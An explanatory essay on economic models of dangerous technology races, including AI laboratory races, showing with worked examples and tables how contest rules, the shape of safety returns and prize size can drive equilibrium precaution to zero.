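# Why models of dangerous technology races predict zero precaution

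## What a corner solution is, and three ways a race model produces one

In a technology race, firms, laboratories or states compete to build something first because coming first is worth more than coming second. Such a race is dangerous when contestants can move faster by taking less care and an accident at one harms all the others. Researchers have written formal models of these races, many of them about artificial intelligence. In several of the models, precaution falls all the way to zero as the winner's reward grows.

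Suppose two food stalls share a wooden market hall. On a festival morning, the stall that opens first gets most of the early trade. Each owner can check the gas fittings before lighting the burners, but each check delays opening by a few minutes. A leak at either stall can burn down the hall and both stalls.

The two stalls are the contestants. Precaution is the speed a contestant gives up to make catastrophe less likely, on a scale from 0 (no checks) to 1 (every check). The prize is what the winner gains over the loser, so it excludes trade that both stalls would get anyway. The shared loss is the damage every contestant suffers if the hall burns, whoever caused the fire. A private loss falls only on the contestant who took the risk, such as a burn on the careless owner's hand.

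Some models follow a race through time and use a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

### From speed to a chance of winning

The faster contestant does not always win. A contest success function is the rule that turns everybody's speed or effort into each contestant's probability of winning, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, survey the forms in use. In the most common one, the ratio form, a contestant with effort e₁ beats a rival with effort e₂ with probability

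e₁^μ / (e₁^μ + e₂^μ).

The exponent μ sets the decisiveness of the contest, which is how strongly a small lead in speed raises the chance of winning. As μ approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As μ approaches infinity, it becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort is certain to win and the losers get nothing for theirs. A contestant who is 10 percent faster than its only rival wins 52 percent of the time when μ is 1, 72 percent when μ is 10 and 99 percent when μ is 50.

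Gan uses a different form, the logit, in which only the gaps between arrival dates matter, so if every laboratory arrived a month earlier, their odds would stay the same. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third when all three are level.

What these functions share is that going faster helps. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) restates this as an axiom: a contestant's own effort strictly raises its chance of winning, up to the point where it is certain to win. Under that axiom every unit of precaution has a price, and whether a contestant takes any depends on whether the harm avoided is worth the price. (The all-pay auction breaks the axiom, since a contestant who is well behind loses nothing by going a little slower still.)

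### Why a contestant undercounts a shared loss

Suppose a fire would cost each of two neighbouring stall owners £1,000. An owner who skips a check puts £2,000 at risk but weighs only £1,000, because the neighbour bears the rest. This can happen even when the owner knows exactly what a fire would do to the neighbour and wishes them no harm. With N identical contestants, each one weighs one Nth of the damage its risk-taking does to the group and none of the damage to people outside the race.

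Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build the same omission into a model of two firms. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and each firm cares only about its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to support if the firms took any of the wider social losses into account.

Undercounting alone does not necessarily push precaution close to zero. In Gan's model, three AI laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making systems more capable. A higher share makes the technology arrive earlier and leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, so a lower share means more precaution. A common rule chosen for the laboratories' joint benefit would set the share at 0.06 percent. If the laboratories choose separately but speed has no effect on who wins the prize, undercounting raises the share to 0.33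 percent. If they compete for the prize but each weighs in full the hazard its own research adds, the share is 3.1 percent. With both undercounting and competition, it is 50 percent. The two effects compound because a laboratory that weighs only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for any given gain from speed.

The sizes are less reliable than the pattern. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and chose the 50 percent figure first, then fitted the strength of the contest to it. The sizes also depend on the assumed danger, which is a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed for the figures above. At 25 percent, undercounting without a contest takes research to 5.2 percent, which is more than the contest produces without undercounting.

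### The test for a corner

The best level of care for one stall depends on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suggest in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams might reach one in practice by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to each other, until no team wants to change its safety level again. The equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Both owners might prefer that both stalls make every check, but neither will do so alone.

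In equilibrium, each contestant has picked its best point on the scale from 0 to 1, given the others' choices. That point is a corner solution if it is 0 or 1, and an interior solution if it lies between them. The two need different tests because a contestant at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction.

Lazzati's *Note 11*, a set of lecture notes on mathematics for economists, gives a short proof of the general rule. If a choice is the best available, no small permitted move away from it can raise the payoff. The change in payoff divided by the size of the move is therefore zero or negative, and so is its limit as the move shrinks, which is the slope in that direction. If the best choice is above zero and below the maximum, a contestant can move both ways, so the slope must be exactly zero. At zero precaution a contestant can only move up, so the slope in that direction can be either zero or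 negative.

For a race this has a concrete reading. Write s for precaution, V for the prize, p(s) for the chance of winning, L for the contestant's own part of the shared loss and q(s) for the chance of catastrophe. In the simplest case the payoff is

U(s) = V·p(s) − L·q(s).

Zero precaution can be best only if the first small unit of precaution takes away at least as much expected value as it adds. It takes away V times the drop in the chance of winning and adds L times the drop in the chance of catastrophe. This condition can hold even for a contestant who thinks catastrophe is likely and severe, if the first unit barely lowers the chance of catastrophe.

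Passing the test does not prove that zero is best, because the test covers only precaution levels close to zero. Lazzati's sufficient condition adds a requirement on the shape of the payoff, which holds, for instance, when the curve bends downward like a hill. An exercise in Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* shows what can happen when the requirement fails. It uses the function (x − 1/3)² on the interval from 0 to 1. If x is precaution and the function is the payoff, the slope at zero is −2/3, so zero passes the test, with a payoff of 1/9. Full precaution gives a payoff of 4/9, four times as much. The only flat point is at one third, where the payoff is 0, the lowest on the interval.

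When a contestant's payoff curve bends upward, the best choice is always at one end of the scale. Each step in a given direction adds more to the payoff than the step before, so a contestant with a reason to start moving has a stronger reason to continue until it reaches the end. This could happen in the market hall. If a gas check is useful only once every fitting has passed, half a check takes time and prevents nothing, so a sensible owner checks every fitting or none.

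Gan finds such a case in a race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which normally lasts 18 months at full speed. When Gan shortens it to 9 months, the usual slope condition for an interior solution can still hold at 50 percent research, but that point is a minimum. A laboratory whose rivals devote 50 percent to research does better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing to the upper limit. Someone who solved only the slope condition would wrongly report moderate precaution, which no laboratory would choose.

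### Slide, jump and two options

A race model can produce zero precaution in three ways, each with a different meaning. In a slide, the best level of precaution falls gradually to zero as the prize grows. In a jump, contestants switch from full to zero precaution at a single threshold, even though they could choose levels in between. In a two-option model, the modeller lets contestants choose only between safe and unsafe, so no intermediate result is possible.

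The market hall example can show all three ways of producing a corner solution, with the rival's behaviour held fixed. As a stall's precaution s rises from 0 to 1, its chance of opening first falls linearly from 50 to 30 percent. Full precaution also lowers the chance of fire by 5 percentage points, which saves an owner with £1,000 at stake £50 on average. In the first column of results, the early checks catch the most likely leaks, so precaution s saves 100(s − s²/2) pounds. In the second, every check saves the same amount. In the third, the savings are the same as in the first, but the owner can choose only 0 or 1.

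| Prize | Early checks save most | Every check saves the same | Early checks save most, only 0 or 1 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| £200 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| £300 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| £400 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| £500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical, but for different reasons. At a prize of £300, the owner in the middle column could choose 0.4 but turns it down, while the owner in the right-hand column would choose 0.4 if it were available. A collapse of precaution in a two-option model is therefore weak evidence about contestants who can cut precaution partway, as most real ones can. A jump is a stronger result, though it depends on the shape of the payoff, which modellers often choose for convenience. The slide also depends on that shape, since it appears here only because the early checks save more than the later ones. In this example, precaution reaches zero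 at a larger prize with the slide than with the jump.

In Gan's model, research rises gradually to its limit as the prize grows. With the contest's decisiveness held fixed, research is 8.4 percent when the prize equals the rest of a laboratory's value, 50 percent when it is three times that value, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when it is nine times. The other 5 percent always goes to safety research, so laboratories at zero precaution still do safety work but give up no speed. Adding laboratories has a similar effect, with research at 11 percent for two laboratories, 50 percent for three, and the limit for four.

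Sorting race models by these routes separates the cases in which contestants reject moderate precaution from those in which nobody offered it to them.

### What "outweighs" has to mean

The owner compares how much precaution lowers the chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, with how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss. The claim that precaution vanishes once the prize outweighs the expected damage is therefore inexact. In the table, the owner stands to lose £1,000 in a fire, but precaution disappears at much smaller prizes, at £500 in every column and at £300 in two of them.

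The prize at which an owner abandons precaution depends on whether it can choose a partial level. An owner choosing between full precaution and none gives it up when 20 percent of the prize exceeds £50, which happens once the prize passes £250. An owner that can adjust precaution gradually keeps some until even the first check is no longer worth making, at a prize of £500. If each owner also weighed the neighbour's loss, both thresholds would double.

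Published models also differ in what a catastrophe destroys. Armstrong and colleagues score a team's own success as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's success somewhere from 0 to 1. Losing the race is therefore never worse than a disaster, yet precaution still goes to zero as skill stops affecting who finishes first. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out the prize along with everything else a laboratory owns, so a bigger prize raises both the reward for speed and the loss from an accident. The prize can shift the balance between speed and caution only through its size relative to the rest of the laboratory's value.

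## A linear race, and what happens when its shape is changed

In the market hall table, one owner chose while the rival's behaviour stayed fixed. In a race both contestants choose, and a small made-up example can show the consequences. Its round numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real danger.

Two contestants choose precaution levels s₁ and s₂, each between 0 and 1. The chance that contestant 1 wins depends only on the gap between them:

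chance of winning = 1/2 + (k/2)(s₂ − s₁).

Here k is the decisiveness of the contest. At k = 0.5, a contestant who takes no precaution against a fully careful rival wins 75 percent of the time. The probability of catastrophe falls in a straight line as the two contestants' average precaution rises:

q = h(1 − (s₁ + s₂)/2).

Let h, the probability when neither takes any precaution, be 0.2. Each contestant then controls half of the danger, and by going from zero to full precaution it removes 10 percentage points of risk, whatever the rival does. A catastrophe costs each contestant D = 1,000, the winner gets a prize B, and each contestant's payoff is

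(chance of winning) × B − qD.

Economists have used the straight-line rule for winning before. *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) uses contests of this kind to cover every level of sensitivity to effort. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) writes the probability of winning as one half plus a slope times the difference in resources, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1. In the race, the probability never hits either limit for k up to 1. Much steeper slopes lead towards the perfectly decisive contest, which behaves differently.

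### Where the jump comes from

Suppose contestant 1 adds a little precaution. Per unit of precaution, its chance of winning falls by k/2, which costs it kB/2. The probability of catastrophe falls by h/2, which saves it hD/2. Neither amount depends on how much precaution anyone is already taking. If the first unit is worth its price, so is every later unit, and if the first is not, none is. Therefore:

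- if kB < hD, both contestants take full precaution;
- if kB > hD, both take none.

The threshold is B = hD/k, which is 400 with these numbers. The risk of catastrophe is zero at a prize of 399 and 20 percent at 401. At exactly 400, every level of precaution gives the same payoff, so any pair of levels is a Nash equilibrium and the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent.

Raising k to 1 halves the threshold to 200, and doubling the damage raises it to 800. Halving h also lowers the threshold to 200, because a less dangerous technology gives each contestant less reason to be careful. With h halved, the jump in risk is from 0 to 10 percent.

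The rival's choice no longer affects the calculation. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, trace this to the form of the rule. When winning depends on a difference between separate contributions, the value of a contestant's extra effort does not depend on what the others do. Risk-neutral contestants then have dominant strategies, meaning choices that are best whatever the others choose. So mistrust plays no part in the collapse of precaution. Above a prize of 400, a contestant drops its own precaution even if its rival is guaranteed to stay careful.

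### What the two would choose together

With a prize of 500, two fully careful contestants each expect 250. If one drops its precaution, it expects 275 and its rival expects 25. If both drop it, each expects 50. Each contestant therefore does better by dropping precaution whatever its rival does, but when both drop it, each expects 200 less than if neither had.

The two payoffs add up to B − 2qD. The chances of winning drop out because one of the two always gets the prize, and speed only affects which one. Precaution can therefore change only the expected damage, so the pair would prefer full precaution however large the prize.

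The contestant who drops its precaution gains 25, and its rival loses 225, of which 100 is extra expected damage and 125 is lost share of the prize. As in the market hall, a contestant who also weighed the rival's damage would have twice the threshold, here 800. To stay careful however large the prize, it would also have to count the share it takes from the rival.

A larger prize can therefore leave both contestants worse off. Raising the prize from 399 to 401 cuts each contestant's expected payoff from 199.5 to 0.5, and the prize has to reach 799 before that payoff returns to 199.5.

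The pair's preference for full precaution depends on speed having no value to them jointly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a study of how the price of computing power affects safety, raises the possibility that developers value having advanced AI sooner even without a competitor. If they do, the pair might prefer less than full precaution. They would still want more precaution than each chooses alone, because each developer's private calculation leaves out the prize its rival loses and the damage its rival suffers.

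### One assumption changed at a time

The linear race assumes that every unit of precaution removes the same amount of risk, and that the winner keeps the prize even if a catastrophe happens. Neither assumption is obviously right. The table below gives each contestant's equilibrium precaution for the linear race and four variants, with the probability of catastrophe in brackets. Every variant has k = 0.5, D = 1,000, a 20 percent risk when neither contestant takes any precaution, and no risk when both take full precaution.

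| Prize | Linear | Diminishing returns | Very steep first returns | Increasing returns | Linear, prize lost in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 (0%) | 0.75 (1%) | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) |
| 300 | 1 (0%) | 0.63 (3%) | 0.44 (7%) | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) |
| 400 | any level (0–20%) | 0.5 (5%) | 0.25 (10%) | 0 or 1 (0, 10 or 20%) | 1 (0%) |
| 500 | 0 (20%) | 0.38 (8%) | 0.16 (12%) | 0 (20%) | 1 (0%) |
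| 600 | 0 (20%) | 0.25 (11%) | 0.11 (13%) | 0 (20%) | 0.33 (13%) |
| 800 | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) | 0.06 (15%) | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) |

**Diminishing returns.** Let the probability of catastrophe be q = (h/2)[(1 − s₁)² + (1 − s₂)²]. One more unit of precaution now saves a contestant hD(1 − s), which is large at first and shrinks to nothing as s approaches 1. The cost in lost chances of winning is still kB/2. The two are equal at

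s = 1 − kB/(2hD),

which gives 0.5 at a prize of 400 and zero from 800 upwards. The jump has become a slide.

This makes the race safer only when the prize is between 400 and 800. In that range the contestants keep the most useful checks, which they would have dropped in the linear race along with all the others. Below 400 it adds some risk, because the contestants start dropping the last, nearly useless checks as soon as there is any prize to win, while the linear race has no risk there at all.

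In any version of this race with diminishing returns, precaution falls to zero when the prize reaches 400 times the ratio of the first unit's risk reduction to the average unit's. In the example, the first unit removes twice as much risk as the average unit, so precaution reaches zero at a prize of 800. If it removed ten times as much, some precaution would remain until the prize reached 4,000.

**Very steep first returns.** Now let q = (h/2)[(1 − √s₁) + (1 − √s₂)]. The square root rises vertically at zero, so the first sliver of precaution removes risk at an unlimited rate and is always worth its price. The best level is

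s = (hD/(2kB))²,

capped at 1. It is 0.25 at a prize of 400 and never reaches zero. Economists call a requirement of this kind an Inada condition, after Ken-Ichi Inada, who introduced such conditions in 1963. Growth theorists impose them on production functions partly in order to rule out corner solutions, such as an economy that accumulates no capital.

A function like this rules out zero precaution by assumption, though that may make little difference in practice. At a prize of 4,000, each contestant takes precaution of 0.0025 and the risk is 19 percent, compared with 20 percent if they take none.

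Precaution has increasing returns when q = (h/2)[(1 − s₁²) + (1 − s₂²)]. The first units barely reduce q, and the last units reduce it the most. The payoff curve bends upward, so the best choice is always either full or zero precaution, and the switch from full to zero stays at 400.

Contestants who adjust in small steps may never reach the best level of precaution. At a prize of 200, full precaution is best, but a contestant starting from zero loses by taking any amount below 0.5, so small experiments would lead it to stay at zero. At a prize of 600, zero is best, but a contestant starting from full precaution loses by cutting a little and gains only by cutting more than half. For any prize below 800, contestants who never consider a large change could therefore stay at either zero or full precaution. Two races with the same prize and dangers could have opposite safety records because their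 contestants started at different levels of precaution.

### Curvature on the winning side

The chance of winning can also be a nonlinear function of spending. Skaperdas and colleagues study contestants who spend resources to persuade an audience. In their symmetric model, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' probabilities of finding favourable evidence, and each extra unit a side spends raises its probability by less than the last. They find equilibria with moderate spending, which Che and Gale's linear version does not produce when each contestant chooses a single level of spending rather than randomising.

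The same change works in the race. If the risk stays linear, speed is x = 1 − s, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the square roots of the two speeds, then the best level of precaution is 1 − (kB/(2hD))². This is 0.75 at a prize of 400 and falls gradually to zero at 800. Precaution jumps only if a contestant never has a reason to stop partway. That is the case when the risk and the chance of winning are both linear, but a little curvature of the right kind in either one gives the contestant a reason to stop.

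*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies one framework to labour markets and AI governance, argues that precaution collapses more generally. It claims that when contestants can choose any level of investment or computing power, the equilibrium is still the maximum feasible acceleration, because more investment always adds some strategic advantage as long as competitors are advancing. That reason is not enough, because the advantage must also exceed the added danger at every speed up to the limit. In the race with diminishing returns, extra speed always raises the chance of winning by the same positive amount, yet at a prize of 400 each contestant stops at half precaution, where the added danger of going faster has grown to match the advantage.

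*The Tragedy of Productivity* also argues that contestants see falling behind as a certain and immediate disaster, and the consequences of racing as uncertain and distant. This is a better argument for maximum speed. In the example, this means that B is very large or D is heavily discounted, and either one could push precaution to zero even with diminishing returns. But precaution would then fall to zero because of the size of the stakes, and someone would have to show that real contestants see the stakes that way.

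### When a catastrophe also destroys the prize

So far the winner has collected B even if a catastrophe happened. That may suit an accident with limited damage, after which the leading firm still has its customers. It does not suit a catastrophe that kills the winner or ends the market. Restore the linear risk and change the payoff to

(chance of winning) × (1 − q)B − qD.

Full precaution is now best up to a prize of 500. Between 500 and about 667, the best level of precaution is 2,000/B − 3, where B is the prize, so it is one third at a prize of 600. Above about 667, the best level is zero.

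Precaution now protects a contestant's chance at the prize as well as shielding it from the damage, so between evenly matched rivals the amount at stake is D + B/2 instead of D. The prize must therefore be larger before contestants begin to cut precaution. Extra speed is also worth less now, because the winner gets the prize only if no catastrophe happens, which becomes less likely as precaution falls.

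Suppose the prize is worth 600. When both contestants are fully careful, one more unit of speed gains 150 through better odds and loses 130 through added danger, so they speed up. When both have dropped all precaution, the prize survives only 80 percent of the time, so a unit of speed gains 120 and still loses 130, and they slow down. At one third of full precaution, the gain and loss are both 130. Racing makes the prize less worth winning, which keeps the contestants from dropping all precaution. The original linear race lacked this effect.

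When a disaster destroys the prize, the risk of losing it can keep precaution above zero however large the prize is. At k = 0.5, this would happen if the risk with no precaution were 50 percent instead of 20, because each increase in the prize would add at least as much to the penalty for danger as to the reward for speed. The same holds at 20 percent risk if k is 0.125 or less, and if k is 0.1 or less, contestants take full precaution at every prize. In the version where the prize survives, a large enough prize always takes precaution to zero.

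In Gan's model, where a catastrophe also destroys the prize, a larger prize can increase racing only up to a ceiling, for a similar reason. The contest's contribution to racing is proportional to its decisiveness multiplied by the prize's share of the industry's total value. That share is one half in the baseline and cannot exceed 1. If the contest were half as decisive and the prize grew indefinitely, the product would approach its baseline value, so by the same formula research would approach its baseline level of about 50 percent and go no further. At the baseline decisiveness, the ceiling is too high to prevent the slide to the limit described earlier.

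Fudenberg and Koh find a stronger reversal. The only equilibrium of the kind they characterise in detail is racing when the payoffs that firms earn over time are low, and pacing when those payoffs are high. In the linear race, a larger B encourages speed because only the winner receives it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, payoffs are a continuing income that disaster would end, so higher payoffs give a firm more to lose. We therefore can't tell much about how rising stakes affect precaution without knowing whether the increase goes only to the winner and whether it would survive a catastrophe.

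The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is one of the race models in which the winner can lose the prize. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own level of safety, and benefits from winning only if it does.

### Which shape fits AI safety work

There is good reason to expect diminishing returns from precaution, because a developer can start with the measures that remove the most risk per day of delay. Simple tests for obvious dangers would come before months of research into unlikely ones. If the measures work independently, this order is enough to produce diminishing returns. The first returns are still finite, though. Measures that cause no delay don't count as precaution here, and contestants at zero precaution could still adopt them. Among measures that do cause delay, even the best removes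 a finite amount of risk per day, so a large enough prize could lead contestants to skip it.

Modellers mostly assume diminishing returns as well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does so in a footnote on a possible extension, where each increase in spending on safety research speeds up learning about safety by less than the one before. Gan gives dedicated safety research square-root returns, so quadrupling it doubles its contribution. Gan also assumes that half of the baseline rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power.

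Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a curve that starts steeply but not infinitely so. Spending reduces the risk exponentially towards a floor that no amount of money can lower. There is no race in the model. A single decision-maker chooses for society, and spending nothing is best when, roughly,

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of the lives expected to be lost to the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Jones's baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

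Jones treats these quantities as very uncertain and draws them from wide ranges in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, and it is zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that safety spending is useless. The runs do show that even a careful society with no rival would spend nothing if the risk were small enough or the first safety measures ineffective enough.

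Increasing returns are also plausible, because some safety measures are like the gas check, which is useless until every fitting has passed. For instance, testing a system for dangerous behaviour prevents no harm unless someone can stop the release when the system fails the test.

Real programmes may combine the two patterns, with little benefit until the basic parts are in place, large gains after that, and smaller ones at the end. In another constructed example, precaution s removes the fraction 3s² − 2s³ of the danger that a contestant controls, in the original race where the prize survives. As the prize grows, each contestant's precaution first falls gradually from 1 to 0.75. Levels between 0 and 0.75 are never best, so at a prize of 450 precaution drops straight to zero, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 3 to 20 percent. An observer who had seen only the gradual decline might reasonably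 have expected it to continue.

In Gan's model, the returns to slowing down follow from how the danger works, and they can have either shape. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer with systems that are already dangerous. Suppose the period of rapid progress lasts 18 months at full speed, and a laboratory devotes half its computing power to research. One more month of delay then lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by 0.108 through knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. If the period lasts 9 months, the same total danger is concentrated in half the time. A month of delay then lowers the hazard by about 0.110 through knowledge but raises it by 0.064 through exposure, so the net benefit is little more than half as large.

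In the 9-month case, each further month of delay becomes more valuable as the laboratory slows from 50 percent research to 16 percent. These increasing returns explain why moderate speeds were the worst choice there. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would raise the risk at every speed in the model, because it would only prolong the exposure.

The shape can also depend on how a developer spends extra resources. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, safety rises with safety work and falls as systems perform better. A developer that increases spending on safety work and performance in the same proportion becomes safer only if the added safety work raises safety more than the better performance lowers it, so good returns to safety work do not guarantee that growing the whole laboratory will improve safety.

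Measurements that could settle the matter are scarce even in better-studied fields. The Gordon-Loeb model, a standard tool for deciding how much to spend on information security, assumes that each further unit of spending reduces a system's vulnerability by less than the one before. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, examines an empirical study of email viruses that favoured one curve for this relationship. The study had compared only two curves, and several different curves could have produced the effect it measured. Willemson concludes that nobody can yet recommend a specific curve. Part of the difficulty is that the benefit of security spending is a loss that didn't happen, and such a benefit is even harder to measure for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

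Expert judgement has not yet filled the gap. Gan's calibration relies on two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan further assumes that the second figure is the effect of a 12-month pause. Even if all this is accepted, two points show only the total effect of a given amount of precaution, not whether the early or the late part of it produces that effect. The difference decides the outcome in the constructed race, where, at a prize of 500 that the winner keeps regardless, curves with identical end points lead contestants to take precaution of 0.38, 0.16 or none.

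## Winner-take-all races modelled as all-pay auctions

In the linear race, the slower contestant still had a chance of winning. Suppose instead that the faster one always wins, however small its lead, and that a coin toss decides ties. The race is then an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Economists use such auctions to model research races, lobbying and competition for promotion (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996, *The all-pay auction with complete information*).

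In the race, a contestant's bid is the precaution it gives up. With the earlier numbers, going from full to zero precaution raises the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which adds 100 to the contestant's expected damage whether or not it wins. Giving up half its precaution adds 50. No contestant can bid more than 100, because precaution cannot fall below zero.

This bid harms the rival as much as the bidder, unlike an ordinary bid. That makes both contestants worse off but does not change how they bid, because neither can control the damage its rival causes. *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2009) shows this for fights over territory in which each side's effort injures the other. If the injuries are the same for winner and loser, the two sides bid exactly as in an ordinary all-pay auction. If the winner's effort harms the loser more than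 the loser's harms the winner, both fight harder, because losing is then worse.

### Undercutting

Suppose the prize is 100 and both contestants take precaution of 0.5, so each wins half the time. If one cuts its precaution to 0.49, it wins for certain, gaining 50 and losing 1 to the added danger. A small enough cut benefits a contestant at any shared level of precaution, because it adds almost no danger and always gains half the prize.

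Contestants undercut each other until both reach zero precaution. A contestant there could still give up on winning, in which case it should choose full precaution, since any level in between also loses and is more dangerous. It would lose half the prize and save 100, so it has no reason to leave zero when the prize is 200 or more. Che and Gale prove in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that when the highest permitted bid is less than half the prize, both contestants bid that amount in every equilibrium.

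If the prize is below 200, a contestant whose rival takes zero precaution does better by returning to full precaution. The rival then needs only the slightest lead, so it raises its own precaution to just below full. The first contestant can now undercut the rival again by taking slightly less precaution, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Mistrust matters here, unlike in the linear race. Even at a prize of 500, a contestant certain that its rival would take full precaution would give up only a little of its own, and the risk would stay close to zero. But a rival that promised full precaution and kept its promise would lose the race.

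### How contestants randomise

When no fixed choice is stable, each contestant in equilibrium chooses its level of precaution at random, with probabilities that leave its rival nothing to gain by favouring one level over another. Baye and colleagues show that two bidders who value the prize equally have only one equilibrium, in which each is equally likely to bid any amount between zero and the value of the prize. They credit the solution for two bidders who value the prize differently to Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*.

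The following worked example applies these results to the race. Let F(b) be the probability that the rival bids less than b. A contestant that bids b expects, before counting the damage its rival causes,

B × F(b) − b.

A contestant's expected payoff must be the same for every bid the contestant uses. A bid close to zero almost never wins and costs almost nothing, so that payoff is zero. The probability that the rival bids below b is therefore F(b) = b/B, where B is the prize. With a prize of 100, bids are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Precaution is also spread evenly over its whole scale, with a mean of 0.5.

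When the prize is 150, contestants would sometimes bid more than 100 if they could. Che and Gale solve the auction with a cap on bids. If the cap m is between half the prize B and the whole prize, bids are spread evenly from 0 to 2m − B, and the remaining probability is at the cap. Here m is 100 and B is 150, so 2m − B is 50. Each contestant takes zero precaution with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes between 0.5 and 1, so mean precaution is 0.25.

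Precaution between 0 and 0.5 is never worthwhile at this prize. A bid of 90 would win only when the rival bids 50 or less, which happens a third of the time, so it would cost 90 for an expected gain of 50. A bid of 100 also ties with a rival at the cap, so it wins two thirds of the time, for an expected gain of 100, equal to its cost.

| Prize | Chance of zero precaution | Range of precaution otherwise | Mean precaution | Average risk of catastrophe |
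|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 125 | 40% | 0.25 to 1 | 0.38 | 12.5% |
| 150 | 67% | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 175 | 86% | 0.75 to 1 | 0.13 | 17.5% |
| 200 or more | 100% | none | 0 | 20% |

Mean precaution falls linearly with the prize B, as 1 − B/200, although individual choices are often extreme. The cap of 100 on bids does not affect the mean until the prize reaches 200. When the prize is between 100 and 200, the cap replaces some bids that would have been above 100, and some that would have been below, with bids of exactly 100.

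For prizes up to 200, the expected damage to each contestant equals the entire prize. Each therefore expects to be worse off than without a race by half the prize, which is 75 when the prize is 150. A contestant that takes full precaution expects the same loss because its rival's speed still harms it, whereas a bidder in an ordinary all-pay auction can avoid any loss by bidding nothing.

### The shape of the risk matters less

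Diminishing returns and very steep first returns preserved some precaution at larger prizes in the earlier races, but they do not in an all-pay auction. A contestant level with its rival at zero loses half the prize if it takes even the first sliver of precaution, so the high value of that sliver cannot save it. Only the total saving from full precaution counts, and in all these variants it is 100. The threshold is therefore 200 in each of them. (Levine and colleagues extend Che and Gale's analysis of equal bidders with a binding cap to costs of any shape.)

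Whether a catastrophe would destroy the prize also matters less. If it would, two contestants who take zero precaution each have a 40 percent chance of winning the prize and keeping it. Zero precaution then becomes stable at a prize of 250, compared with about 667 in the noisier race with k = 0.5.

### Noise in who wins

In most real races, the smallest lead does not guarantee victory. The straight-line rule for winning shows what happens as a noisier race approaches that extreme. If its decisiveness k is raised above 1, with the chance of winning capped between 0 and 1, a lead of 1/k in speed is enough to win for certain. Full precaution by both contestants is stable only up to a prize of 200/k, because above that either one gains by taking exactly this lead. Zero precaution by both is stable for prizes of 200 or more, whatever the value of k. For prizes between 200/k and 200, contestants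 have to randomise.

At k = 1 both limits are 200, which gives the single jump of the linear race. Contestants randomise at prizes from 100 to 200 at k = 2, and from 20 to 200 at k = 10. Making a race more decisive than k = 1 therefore makes contestants start cutting precaution at smaller prizes, but does not lower the prize at which precaution is certain to disappear. That prize stays at 200 because a contestant level with its rival can lose at most half the prize by slowing down, and a full retreat already loses that much at k = 1.

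In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun find a related pattern when the rule for choosing the winner is smoother and several contestants value the prize differently. When noise is moderate or high, no contestant randomises and at most one puts in any effort. When noise is low, some contestants randomise, but not necessarily all.

### A known head start

Suppose that, instead of the two contestants starting equal, one has a known lead of 0.2, so its rival must give up 0.2 more precaution to draw level. Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, solves this case for two contestants without a cap. At a prize of 100, each takes full precaution 20 percent of the time. Average precaution is 0.68 for the leader and 0.52 for the follower, and the average risk falls from 10 to 8 percent. If the lead were so large that the follower had to give up as much as the prize is worth to catch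 up, both would take full precaution all the time.

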